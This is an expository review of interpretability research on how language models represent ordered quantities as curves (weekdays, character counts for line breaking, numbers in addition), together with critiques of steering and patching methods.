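Swapping days tests only the positions of the days themselves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also tested the positions between them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They intervened at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model has largely worked out its answer.

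They also treated the outputs as points in a space. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens. The overlap between two such lists p and q is

√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) + …

and the Hellinger distance between them is √(1 − overlap). It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose the model gives the right day 90 percent and each of its neighbours 5 percent. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. Small leaks of probability to neighbouring days are therefore enough to arrange the outputs in a ring, and Wurgaft and colleagues found such a ring. They fitted one curve through the average activations and another through the average outputs.

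Moving along the activation curve shifted probability from each day to the next. Moving along the straight line instead made the output jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made tokens that weren't days more probable than any single day. The score for each path is the negative logarithm of the overlap between each output and the nearest point on the output curve, summed over 50 points along the path. A lower score means that the outputs stay closer to ones the model produces without intervention.

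| Task | Prompts | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve did better on every task, by an average factor of 2.8. The absolute difference is modest for weekdays, where the totals, divided over the 50 points, correspond to a typical overlap of about 99 percent on the curve and 98 percent on the straight line. For ages, the overlap is about 90 percent on the curve and 76 percent on the straight line.

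Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This difference probably matters little to the result. The activations for the 49 weekday prompts can differ from each other along at most 48 directions, so the 64 components include everything that distinguishes them. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts, and the curve's advantage is about as large on these two tasks as on the others. Because the components include all the variation among the weekday prompts, the weekday experiment doesn't locate the information in any small part of the activation. The study has no random-subspace control.

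The comparison with a single straight line is a weak test of smoothness, because the fitted curve passes exactly through every centroid. A path along it from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model would very likely answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A path of straight segments joining each centroid to the next would pass through the same points. If it produced equally natural outputs, the experiment would support the order of the days but not a smooth curve between them.

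Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves match closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. These correlations are not very surprising, although Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents the match as striking because the two geometries need not have aligned at all. The distance from age 20 to age 60 along either curve is the sum of 40 small steps. If the steps are similar in size, distance along the curve is nearly proportional to the difference in age, whatever the curve's shape. The correlations therefore show that both curves have the same order and roughly even spacing, and for letters and ages the researchers had supplied the order themselves.

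Their harder task is better evidence because the order comes from the prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that reproduced the grid, although its training text could not have arranged the nouns that way. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions up or down within a column, and steering along the other moved them sideways. A similar experiment with a 9 × 9 cylinder also worked.

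In a further test on weekdays, the researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days to a given day. The model was less certain when the number was larger, and its activations formed a stack of circles, one for each range of numbers. Steering the activations around each of the first three circles moved the model's answer through the days in order, and the model was less certain on each successive circle.

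In all these tasks, the model has to give the quantity itself as the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to more abstract concepts, such as refusal or sycophancy, whose effects are spread over a whole response.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve, for example on the way from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began with a straight line and could bend it in 32 dimensions. It did not reward closeness to the activation curve.

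The resulting paths still bent towards the activation curve. R², where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with between 0.23 and 0.42 for straight lines. This test is more informative than steering along the curve, because the bend came from the outputs alone.

However, two details of the method make the paths more likely to agree. Before comparing the paths, the researchers projected them onto the few directions in which the activation curve varies, so deviations in other directions didn't count. For months, letters and ages, they also penalised activations of unusual length, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". This suggests that the model can produce similar outputs from activations far from the curve. The penalty helps to select paths that stay near ordinary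 activations.

### Car positions and beliefs about numbers

The same study includes the video model of a car in a valley that Goodfire used to introduce the idea. The model's encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. As the car's position changes, these activations form a curve that nearly closes on itself, because frames of the car at the left wall and at the goal have similar activations. The straight-line distance between two activations therefore has a correlation of only 0.06 with the distance between the car's positions along the curve.

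In the reverse test, paths found from the outputs lie 0.29 from the curve on average, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated these outputs, a probability for each position, from the activation's distance to points on the curve, so any path that reproduces the right probabilities must return to the curve. The independent evidence comes from the frames the model drew, which were coherent only along the curve.

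In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. No single token gives the mean, but after about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied and the standard deviation stayed the same, the model's activations lay on a curve.

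The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line between them, the predicted mean was about right, but the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve changed the mean and largely preserved the spread.

This was not a foregone conclusion. If the halfway activation had produced an even mixture of the two distributions, the standard deviation would have been √(100² + 200²), or about 224. But if the model's logits were weighted sums of the activation, the straight line would have averaged the logarithms of the two distributions, and the average of

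−(x − 300)² / (2 × 100²) and −(x − 700)² / (2 × 100²)

is, apart from a constant, −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²). That is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation of 100. A straight line can therefore preserve the spread in principle, and the experiment shows that in this model it doesn't.

An independent reproduction on the same model obtained both steering results and confirmed that the activation curves exist, but it failed to reproduce one claim about probes. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that a probe for a mean of 350 closely resembles an interpolation between the probes for 300 and 400. The resemblance was much weaker in the reproduction, even with the original code.

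Another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues complicates the idea that the curve is the natural route. Partway through a list, they switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700. The predicted mean adapted quickly, but the predictions first became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. So even without steering, the model temporarily makes broad predictions when the evidence changes, somewhat like those that straight-line steering produces. Such predictions are natural just after a change, though not during a steady stream of numbers.

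### Dormant pathways

Intervening on a subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that carries no information about the quantity in ordinary runs.

Suppose, for example, that an activation is (a, b), where a is 1 for Monday and −1 for Thursday but is not read by any later layer, and b strongly affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces Thursday's component, −0.71, with Monday's, 0.71, which moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because b is now 1. This makes the diagonal seem to store the day, even though the model never uses a, and b carries no information about the day in ordinary runs.

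The risk of this illusion is highest when researchers search for the subspace with the largest effect on the output, because that search would favour the diagonal. Principal component analysis would have picked the first number, and patching that would have done nothing. The weekday swaps and the forward steering experiments chose their subspaces from activations and labels, which reduces the risk. The reverse test searched for a path by its effect on the output, so its risk is higher, although the search was restricted to directions of high variance.

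*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. The first objection is a good reason not to reject a subspace merely because part of it has no effect on later layers, since that is probably true of most subspaces. But it is still useful to separate out the part that does affect later layers and check whether that part varies with the quantity in ordinary runs, which it doesn't in the example above.

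### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (0, 1) also differs from both ordinary activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Grant and colleagues showed in 2025 that common interventions can push activations outside their normal range. If later layers ignore the unusual part, it does no harm. Otherwise, the experiment may show how the model responds to an unusual activation rather than how it normally computes.

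The weekday swaps are open to this criticism. They set everything outside the plane of the circle to an average over 49 prompts, which creates a combination that no single prompt produces. Engels and colleagues also tested other points in the plane, as far out as twice the circle's radius. The effect on the answers still shows that the plane can control them. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the activation normally contributes little, because the intervention removed the variation in the rest.

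The main argument for steering along a fitted curve is that it keeps the activation closer to its normal range. However, the prompts produce activations near the centroids, and the curve between them is a guess. For weekdays, researchers could check the curve with phrases such as "very late on Monday", which Engels and colleagues used to find activations between two days. If those activations lay on the fitted curve, the points between the centroids would correspond to activations the model produces without steering.

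Researchers can check whether an altered activation is unusual by comparing its distance from its nearest ordinary neighbours with the usual distance between neighbours. They should also check later layers, because an activation can look ordinary where they change it and still produce unusual ones further on.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Showing that a network implements an algorithm requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map is linear, a successful intervention is evidence about the network, because the map can only rotate, stretch and project. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be arbitrarily nonlinear, almost any algorithm can be matched to any network. They also found maps that perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with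 random weights, which cannot do the task.

An intervention can succeed every time even if the circle exists only in the map used to perform it. For example, if the activations for the seven days of the week are distinct but scattered at random, a sufficiently flexible map can still send them to seven evenly spaced points on a circle and back again. To "rotate" Monday by two days, one maps its activation to the circle, turns it, and maps the result back to the activation for Wednesday. The model then behaves as if it had received Wednesday.

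This matters for manifold steering, because a curve fitted through labelled centroids is a nonlinear map. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting the curve to naturally occurring activations helps to rule out such degenerate solutions. It does help, because the researchers can't choose where the centroids fall. But a smooth curve can be fitted through any seven points, so the fit alone doesn't rule out a degenerate solution.

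A stronger control leaves out some values. One could fit the age curve without ages 40 to 45, move the activation into the gap, and check whether the model outputs the missing ages in order. A map that had only memorised the centroids would be unlikely to pass this test. The same method could compare a smooth curve with straight segments, since the two predict different activations in the gap. One should also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, where a good method should fail.

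### Which weights use the curve

An experiment passes all these checks if the subspace varies with the quantity in ordinary runs, the altered activations are normal, and the curve predicts outputs for values not used to fit it. Passing them shows that the rest of the network responds to position on the curve, but several mechanisms could produce this response.

In networks trained on modular addition, rotating one input's position on the circle produces the correct new answer under both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms, so recording only the final answers would not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues also had to examine the pattern of scores and the calculation behind it.

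The choice of layer to steer also limits what the experiment can show. The weekday swaps changed the starting day before the model had added anything, so the altered day passed through the calculation. But they don't show which heads or neurons added the number of days, or whether they rotated the circle to do it. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer after most of the calculation was over, so their curve could control the model's output without being used in the addition. They list controlling intermediate quantities as future work.

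Closing this gap takes the weights test, which researchers applied to character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside their interventions.

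## Case study: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often keep every line within a fixed number of characters. A language model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only tokens, which are not labeled with their length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They described the numerical steps both as interactions between dictionary features and as operations on curves, and they checked the most important step against the model's weights. Few studies of a large language model allow such a direct comparison of the two descriptions.

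### The aluminum prompt

The main example has a limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should predict a newline, the character that ends a line. If the prompt describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model should continue the line.

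The prompt doesn't include the limit. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it too long at 53. The limit could therefore be from 49 to 52 characters, and "aluminum" with its full stop would fit only if the limit were 52. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.79, and some doubt seems reasonable.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into two groups of features, one for the current position in the line and one for the width of the previous line. Together, these two groups activate features for the distance from the limit, which combine with features for the next word to predict the newline. The features come from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

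To study each stage on more than one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, predicting newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Representing the count

On the word "called", the graph shows two features that respond to the position in the line, one at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65. The whole collection has ten features that respond smoothly to the character count. Their ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. In the discrete description, the model's estimate of the count consists of the activations of these ten features.

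To describe the geometry, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. The top six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance in these averages. The averages form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

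A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would mean a typical error of about five characters. A probe that treated the 150 counts as separate classes had an error of the same size. That is too imprecise for the aluminum prompt, where the word is only two characters too long to fit. In later layers, the response to each count becomes narrower, so the estimate improves.

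Two interventions show that the model uses the information in this subspace. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace from one early layer. The model's prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly at all elsewhere, and removing a random subspace of the same size served as a control. In the second, they changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum prompt. For a new count c, they replaced each activation a with

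a − (average activation at the original count) + (average activation at c)

Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, was enough to change whether Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the line.

Unlike steering between weekdays, the second intervention did not require guessing what lies between two values, because character counts are whole numbers and the researchers had an average activation for each one. But like the weekday swaps, it would also have worked with 150 unordered points, so it doesn't show that the model uses their order along the curve.

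### How attention heads build the count

The model has to add up token lengths to count the characters in the current line. Its token embeddings encode these lengths, from 1 to 14 characters, in a circle that also oscillates along a third dimension. Features for short, medium and long words cover overlapping parts of this circle. Attention heads do most of the addition, affecting the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

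Each of these heads uses the last newline as a marker. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If its attention covers eight tokens and no longer reaches the newline, at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens must have passed, and it writes an estimate of about 48 characters. It then raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average, or lowers it if they are shorter.

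Each first-layer head crudely distinguishes early positions in the line from late ones. Geometrically, each writes along almost a single direction. Because the heads switch at different points in the line, their sum moves mainly in one direction and then in another, tracing a curve. Second-layer heads take this first estimate of position as input and refine it.

To test how much of the count these heads account for, Gurnee and colleagues summed their outputs and used the count whose probe responded most strongly as the prediction. Predictions from the five main heads in the first layer matched the true count with an R² of 0.93, and those from eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The linear probe on the full activation still has a smaller error, but it also has access to the output of the MLPs and other heads.

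The two descriptions are about equally useful here. The curve explains why several heads are necessary, because a head that writes in only one direction cannot produce a curve by itself. But explaining what a particular head does still requires describing which tokens it attends to and when it switches.

### Estimating the space left

At each newline, the model also stores the width of the line that just ended. It does this with a partly different set of heads and another family of features, which divide up the possible widths much as the ten features divide up the count. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or give more weight to recent lines.

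The model then has to compare the character count with the line width. In the discrete description, the aluminum graph contains an attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head. It attends from the current token to the last newline mainly because of two features. The feature at the current token responds to counts of 35 to 50, and the feature at the newline responds to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. When the head attends to the newline, it activates features that detect the approaching end of the line.

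In the geometric description, the head rotates one curve relative to the other. The evidence comes from probes trained for each line width and each character count. In the residual stream, the probes' directions matched best when the count equalled the width, but even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the head's QK weights were applied to the probes, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each width best matched a slightly smaller count. The QK weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

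A simplified version with a single circle shows why this works for any line width. Put the count i at the angle iθ and the width k at the angle kθ. If the head's weights rotate one circle by εθ, its score for attending to the newline is

cos((k − i − ε)θ)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If the model stored the character count i and the line width k as lengths along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k. At a count of 42, it would be twice as high in a 100-character line, with 58 characters left, as in a 50-character line, with 8 left, so no threshold on the score could detect the end of the line at every width.

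The rotation is also informative because it requires a single matrix that shifts every point along the curve by about the same amount. Most winding curves with sharp bends have no such matrix, but curves made of sine and cosine waves do. Gurnee and colleagues found that a set of these waves captured at most 10 percent less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components. This gap exists partly because the curve's resolution gets coarser as the count increases.

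A single boundary head cannot determine how many characters remain. A head that responds most strongly at about 11, for example, responds equally at 5 and 17, and the first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined did confuse those two. They had predicted from the geometry that there would be other heads, and they found them, usually in sets of about three within a layer. Each has a different offset, so one head's output changes quickly where another's hardly changes. Each output varies along almost a single direction, but the sum of the three traces a curve in two dimensions on which the possible distances are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions hold 92 percent of the variance in the averages for each number of remaining characters. Removing them mainly damaged the prediction of newlines, and substituting the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction on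 the aluminum prompt.

The boundary heads are the strongest evidence in the study that the model uses a curve. The researchers found the rotation in these heads' weights but not in a random head's, and the three heads' responses peaked in different places, as their weights implied. A discrete account can describe the same weights as connections between features, but the rotation explains why those connections follow a regular pattern.

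### Whether the next word fits

The most influential feature in the aluminum graph appears late in the model. It activates when the next word would exceed the limit, making the newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one of the features that the boundary heads activate. Other late features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

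The geometric account of this step is simple. About nine tenths of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters left and each length of the next word, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curved only moderately. If one treats them as straight lines along orthogonal directions u and v of length 1, the activation for i characters left and a next word of length j is

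iu + jv

and its dot product with u − v is i − j. The line should break when this is negative. With spaces and full stops included, it is 8 − 10 = −2 for "aluminum" and 8 − 5 = 3 for "tin". A flat plane can therefore separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't.

On real text, the plane derived from these averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it shouldn't 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

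This evidence is weaker than that for the boundary heads. It shows that the activations contain the answer in a convenient form, but Gurnee and colleagues did not trace weights that read the plane. They also acknowledge that the model must do something more complicated for words of several tokens. The geometric description has little advantage here because the linear representation hypothesis would also predict two nearly straight, orthogonal directions.

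### Inserting "@@"

On a wider range of text, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the characters "@@" instead. Git uses "@@" as a marker in files that list changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting after the marker. If the same heads measure line width in ordinary prose, a stray "@@" should disrupt the measurement, so the researchers tested this prediction.

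The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newlines, and the model no longer predicted the newline as before. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs, including ">>", "}}" and "||", badly disrupted the prediction, and most of these are used in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The effect also appeared when the researchers explicitly asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

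This is good evidence that the researchers found the right heads, because the test used input unlike the text they had used to work out the mechanism. The result doesn't favour curves over features, since the prediction depended only on where the heads attend.

### Duality and the complexity tax

One of the two general conclusions Gurnee and colleagues draw is that features and manifolds are dual descriptions of the same object. The activations of the ten features determine the model's estimate of the count, apart from reconstruction error. The nearest point on the curve also determines the estimate, and the distance from the origin measures confidence. The weights of a boundary head can likewise be written as a table of connections between count features and width features, or as a rotation of one curve against the other.

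Their second conclusion is that the discrete description carries a "complexity tax", even if it is true. Suppose ten features cover the line width, as ten cover the count. The discrete description of one boundary head then needs a table of 100 connections, while the geometric one needs only two curves and an offset, so the geometric description passes the economy test on this step. But the discrete description could recover much of the lost simplicity by sorting both sets of features by their ranges. The strong connections would then form a diagonal band in the table, and the offset would be the distance between this band and the main diagonal.

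The duality is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all respond at about 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another prefers long lines, and the third prefers positions close to the limit. The curve can't show these differences because it averages over all line widths. A surface with line width as a second coordinate could presumably show them, but it was the features that revealed the need for that coordinate.

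Dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. This is a reason to take the ten features seriously as units. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that a larger dictionary might keep dividing a curve into finer pieces, but that did not happen here. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the features are anchored by the start of the line, which a closed circle would not have. But the agreement could also come from the method, since crosscoders with the same training objective may tend to divide a curve the same way regardless of how the model uses it.

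The order of discovery also supports using features. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone, without success. They trained one-dimensional probes, did not distinguish the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at newlines. They learned from the attribution graph which quantities to separate and where to find them.

The features alone were not enough either. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading through examples did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known line widths. One family, for instance, represents how much space was left when a line ended, which is useful because a line that stops six characters short implies that the next word did not fit in those six characters.

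That last step requires a quantity that researchers can name and vary. Character counts are easy to label, but nobody has a comparable scale for what makes "aluminum" the right answer to a question about element 13, and Gurnee and colleagues used only features for that part of the task. The study therefore supports duality for numerical quantities with known values, but doesn't test it for the model's knowledge of chemistry. The researchers also warn that the geometric analysis took them a lot of time.

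### The curve in open models

Only Anthropic has access to the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and tested several families of models on them. Gemma 2 models predicted between 71 and 78 percent of the newlines correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 percent. The amount of wrapped text in the training data is a more likely cause of this difference than model size, because a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64 percent and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20 percent.

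The table gives the layer where a linear probe predicted the position most accurately, the probe's R² at that layer, and the share of variance in the average activations that the top three principal components explained.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
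| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models that did well on the task mostly had a smooth, ordered curve, and sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 had features that each peaked at a different position. The automatic labels for these features often missed their role, which is consistent with the trouble Gurnee and colleagues had interpreting their own features.

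The results for the open models differ from the original study in two ways. The models' curves fit mostly into three dimensions instead of six, and the layer where a probe read the count best was never one of the first two. However, a probe only shows where the count is easiest to read, so these models may use it at other layers.

A difference in method may explain some of the disagreement. Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width. When the width is 150 characters, a count of 142 always leaves eight, so their probe could succeed by using either the count or the space left. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so the same count could leave different amounts of space. If a later layer contains a clear estimate of the space left, researchers who test only one width would mistake it for a count.

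The helix in the open models may also depend on the range tested. In the three large models for which Sinii and Balagansky found a good fit, one full turn took about 155 characters, close to the 150 they tested. A curve that makes only about one turn over the tested range might not be a helix.

### Does Llama use the helix?

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the curve in Llama 3.1 8B with interventions. They measured the average distance, in characters, between the model's first predicted line break and the correct one. At a width of 150, removing the top three principal components of the count at layer 5 increased this error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. Llama therefore uses the count in this small subspace, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

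They then tested whether making the curve more regular would improve the model's predictions. They defined an ideal helix from three probes, two for the angle and one for the count itself, and trained a small set of added weights in the model's first six layers to move the activations towards it, without using the model's output. For widths up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3, compared with 4.6 when they trained the same number of weights directly on predicting the text.

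Control experiments weaken this apparent support for the helix. Training the activations to give the right count along a single probe, with no helix, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement, reducing the error to 7.9 characters. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model, its error barely changed, falling to 12.9, so most of the benefit of the training must lie outside those coordinates. Removing the three coordinates from the original model also had little effect within the range of widths used to fit them, whereas removing the top three principal components had a large effect. Later layers apparently depend on different directions from the ones where a probe can best read the count.

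The helix also failed beyond the range used to fit it. It explained 69 percent of the variance in the three coordinates for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve did not make a second turn. So there is good evidence that Llama uses a low-dimensional representation of the count, but much weaker evidence that it uses a helix. Todd and colleagues did not look for heads that rotate the curve, so their results do not show whether Llama compares the count with the line width the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

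### Other counting tasks

Evidence for the comparison step also comes from a different task in Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write a sentence of a fixed length that ended in a given word. They found a group of components that compares the current position with the target length, and report that its geometry follows the same pattern as the boundary detection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model also uses these components in other tasks, including some where it has to infer the target length from context. This extends the result to another company's model, although two of the three researchers also worked on the original study.

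Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), found more mixed results when they examined bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. One-dimensional curves with overlapping features appeared only where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't fit this division, because the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens and still represents the result on a clean curve. Line breaking may be an exception because it is so common in training data and the model does it so well. Gurnee and colleagues give the same reasons for why their mechanism was so easy to see.

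*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained only to break lines at one width, the count curve appeared at about the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training and did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This timing links the curve to the behaviour more closely than a plot of the finished model could. However, because the experiment removed the whole subspace, it shows when the network began to depend on the count but doesn't show which property of the curve it depends on.

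## Case study: how language models add numbers

One team described the line-breaking computation in two ways. The descriptions of addition come from four teams using different methods, and they sound harder to reconcile. One of the four concludes that language models add by rotating a helix, while another concludes that the models have no algorithm, only a large collection of narrow rules.

### Tracing 36 + 59

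In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The attribution graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly. A feature for first numbers ending in 6 and one for second numbers ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

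The lookup feature is necessary because a dictionary feature of this kind can't detect a sum in one step. Such a dictionary feature is active when p(a) + q(b) is positive, where p(a) is the first number's contribution and q(b) the second's. Suppose one were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which make 5. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both be positive. But p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) contain the same four terms, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature would therefore be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

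When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The paths therefore seem largely separate. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

The same lookup feature is active in text without a plus sign. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, and they don't quantify how much of its arithmetic the features explain.

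When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. We therefore can't use its explanation to determine which description is right.

### The same sum on a circle

One can also represent the last digit as a position on a circle of period 10. Each number n is at an angle of n × 36 degrees, so 36 has the same position as 6, and 59 has the same position as 9. Adding the angles for 6 (216 degrees) and 9 (324 degrees) gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5.

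The circle and a set of ten last-digit features contain the same information. For example, a feature for numbers ending in 6 can be read from the circle as

ReLU(cos(36° × (n − 6)) − 0.81)

This is 0.19 if n ends in 6 and zero otherwise. Conversely, if each of the ten features writes a vector pointing to its own position on the circle, the active feature's vector gives the point.

As with the weekdays, the circle description combines two digits with a single rule, rotation, while the feature description uses a table, here with 100 entries. A complete table gives the same last digit as the rotation for every pair, so we can't tell from correct answers alone which one a model uses.

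### The helix in GPT-J

The best-developed geometric account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 percent. They approximated each number's activation as a weighted sum of nine quantities, which are the number a itself and

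cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this would be an ordinary helix. With four, it is a straight line combined with four circles.

To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran GPT-J on a sum whose first number was not a, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer that would be correct with a as the first number. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent of the 8.34 produced by the real activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by only 3.09. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. A control helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, whereas a shape flexible enough to fit any order would still have worked.

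In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the most important 1 percent of neurons as waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these waves kept about 75 percent of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how the MLPs turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They call the algorithm the Clock and suggest that it uses the trigonometric identities known from small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza algorithm also starts and ends with circles, so the evidence for rotation in the strict sense is weaker than the evidence for the helix. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use additional methods.

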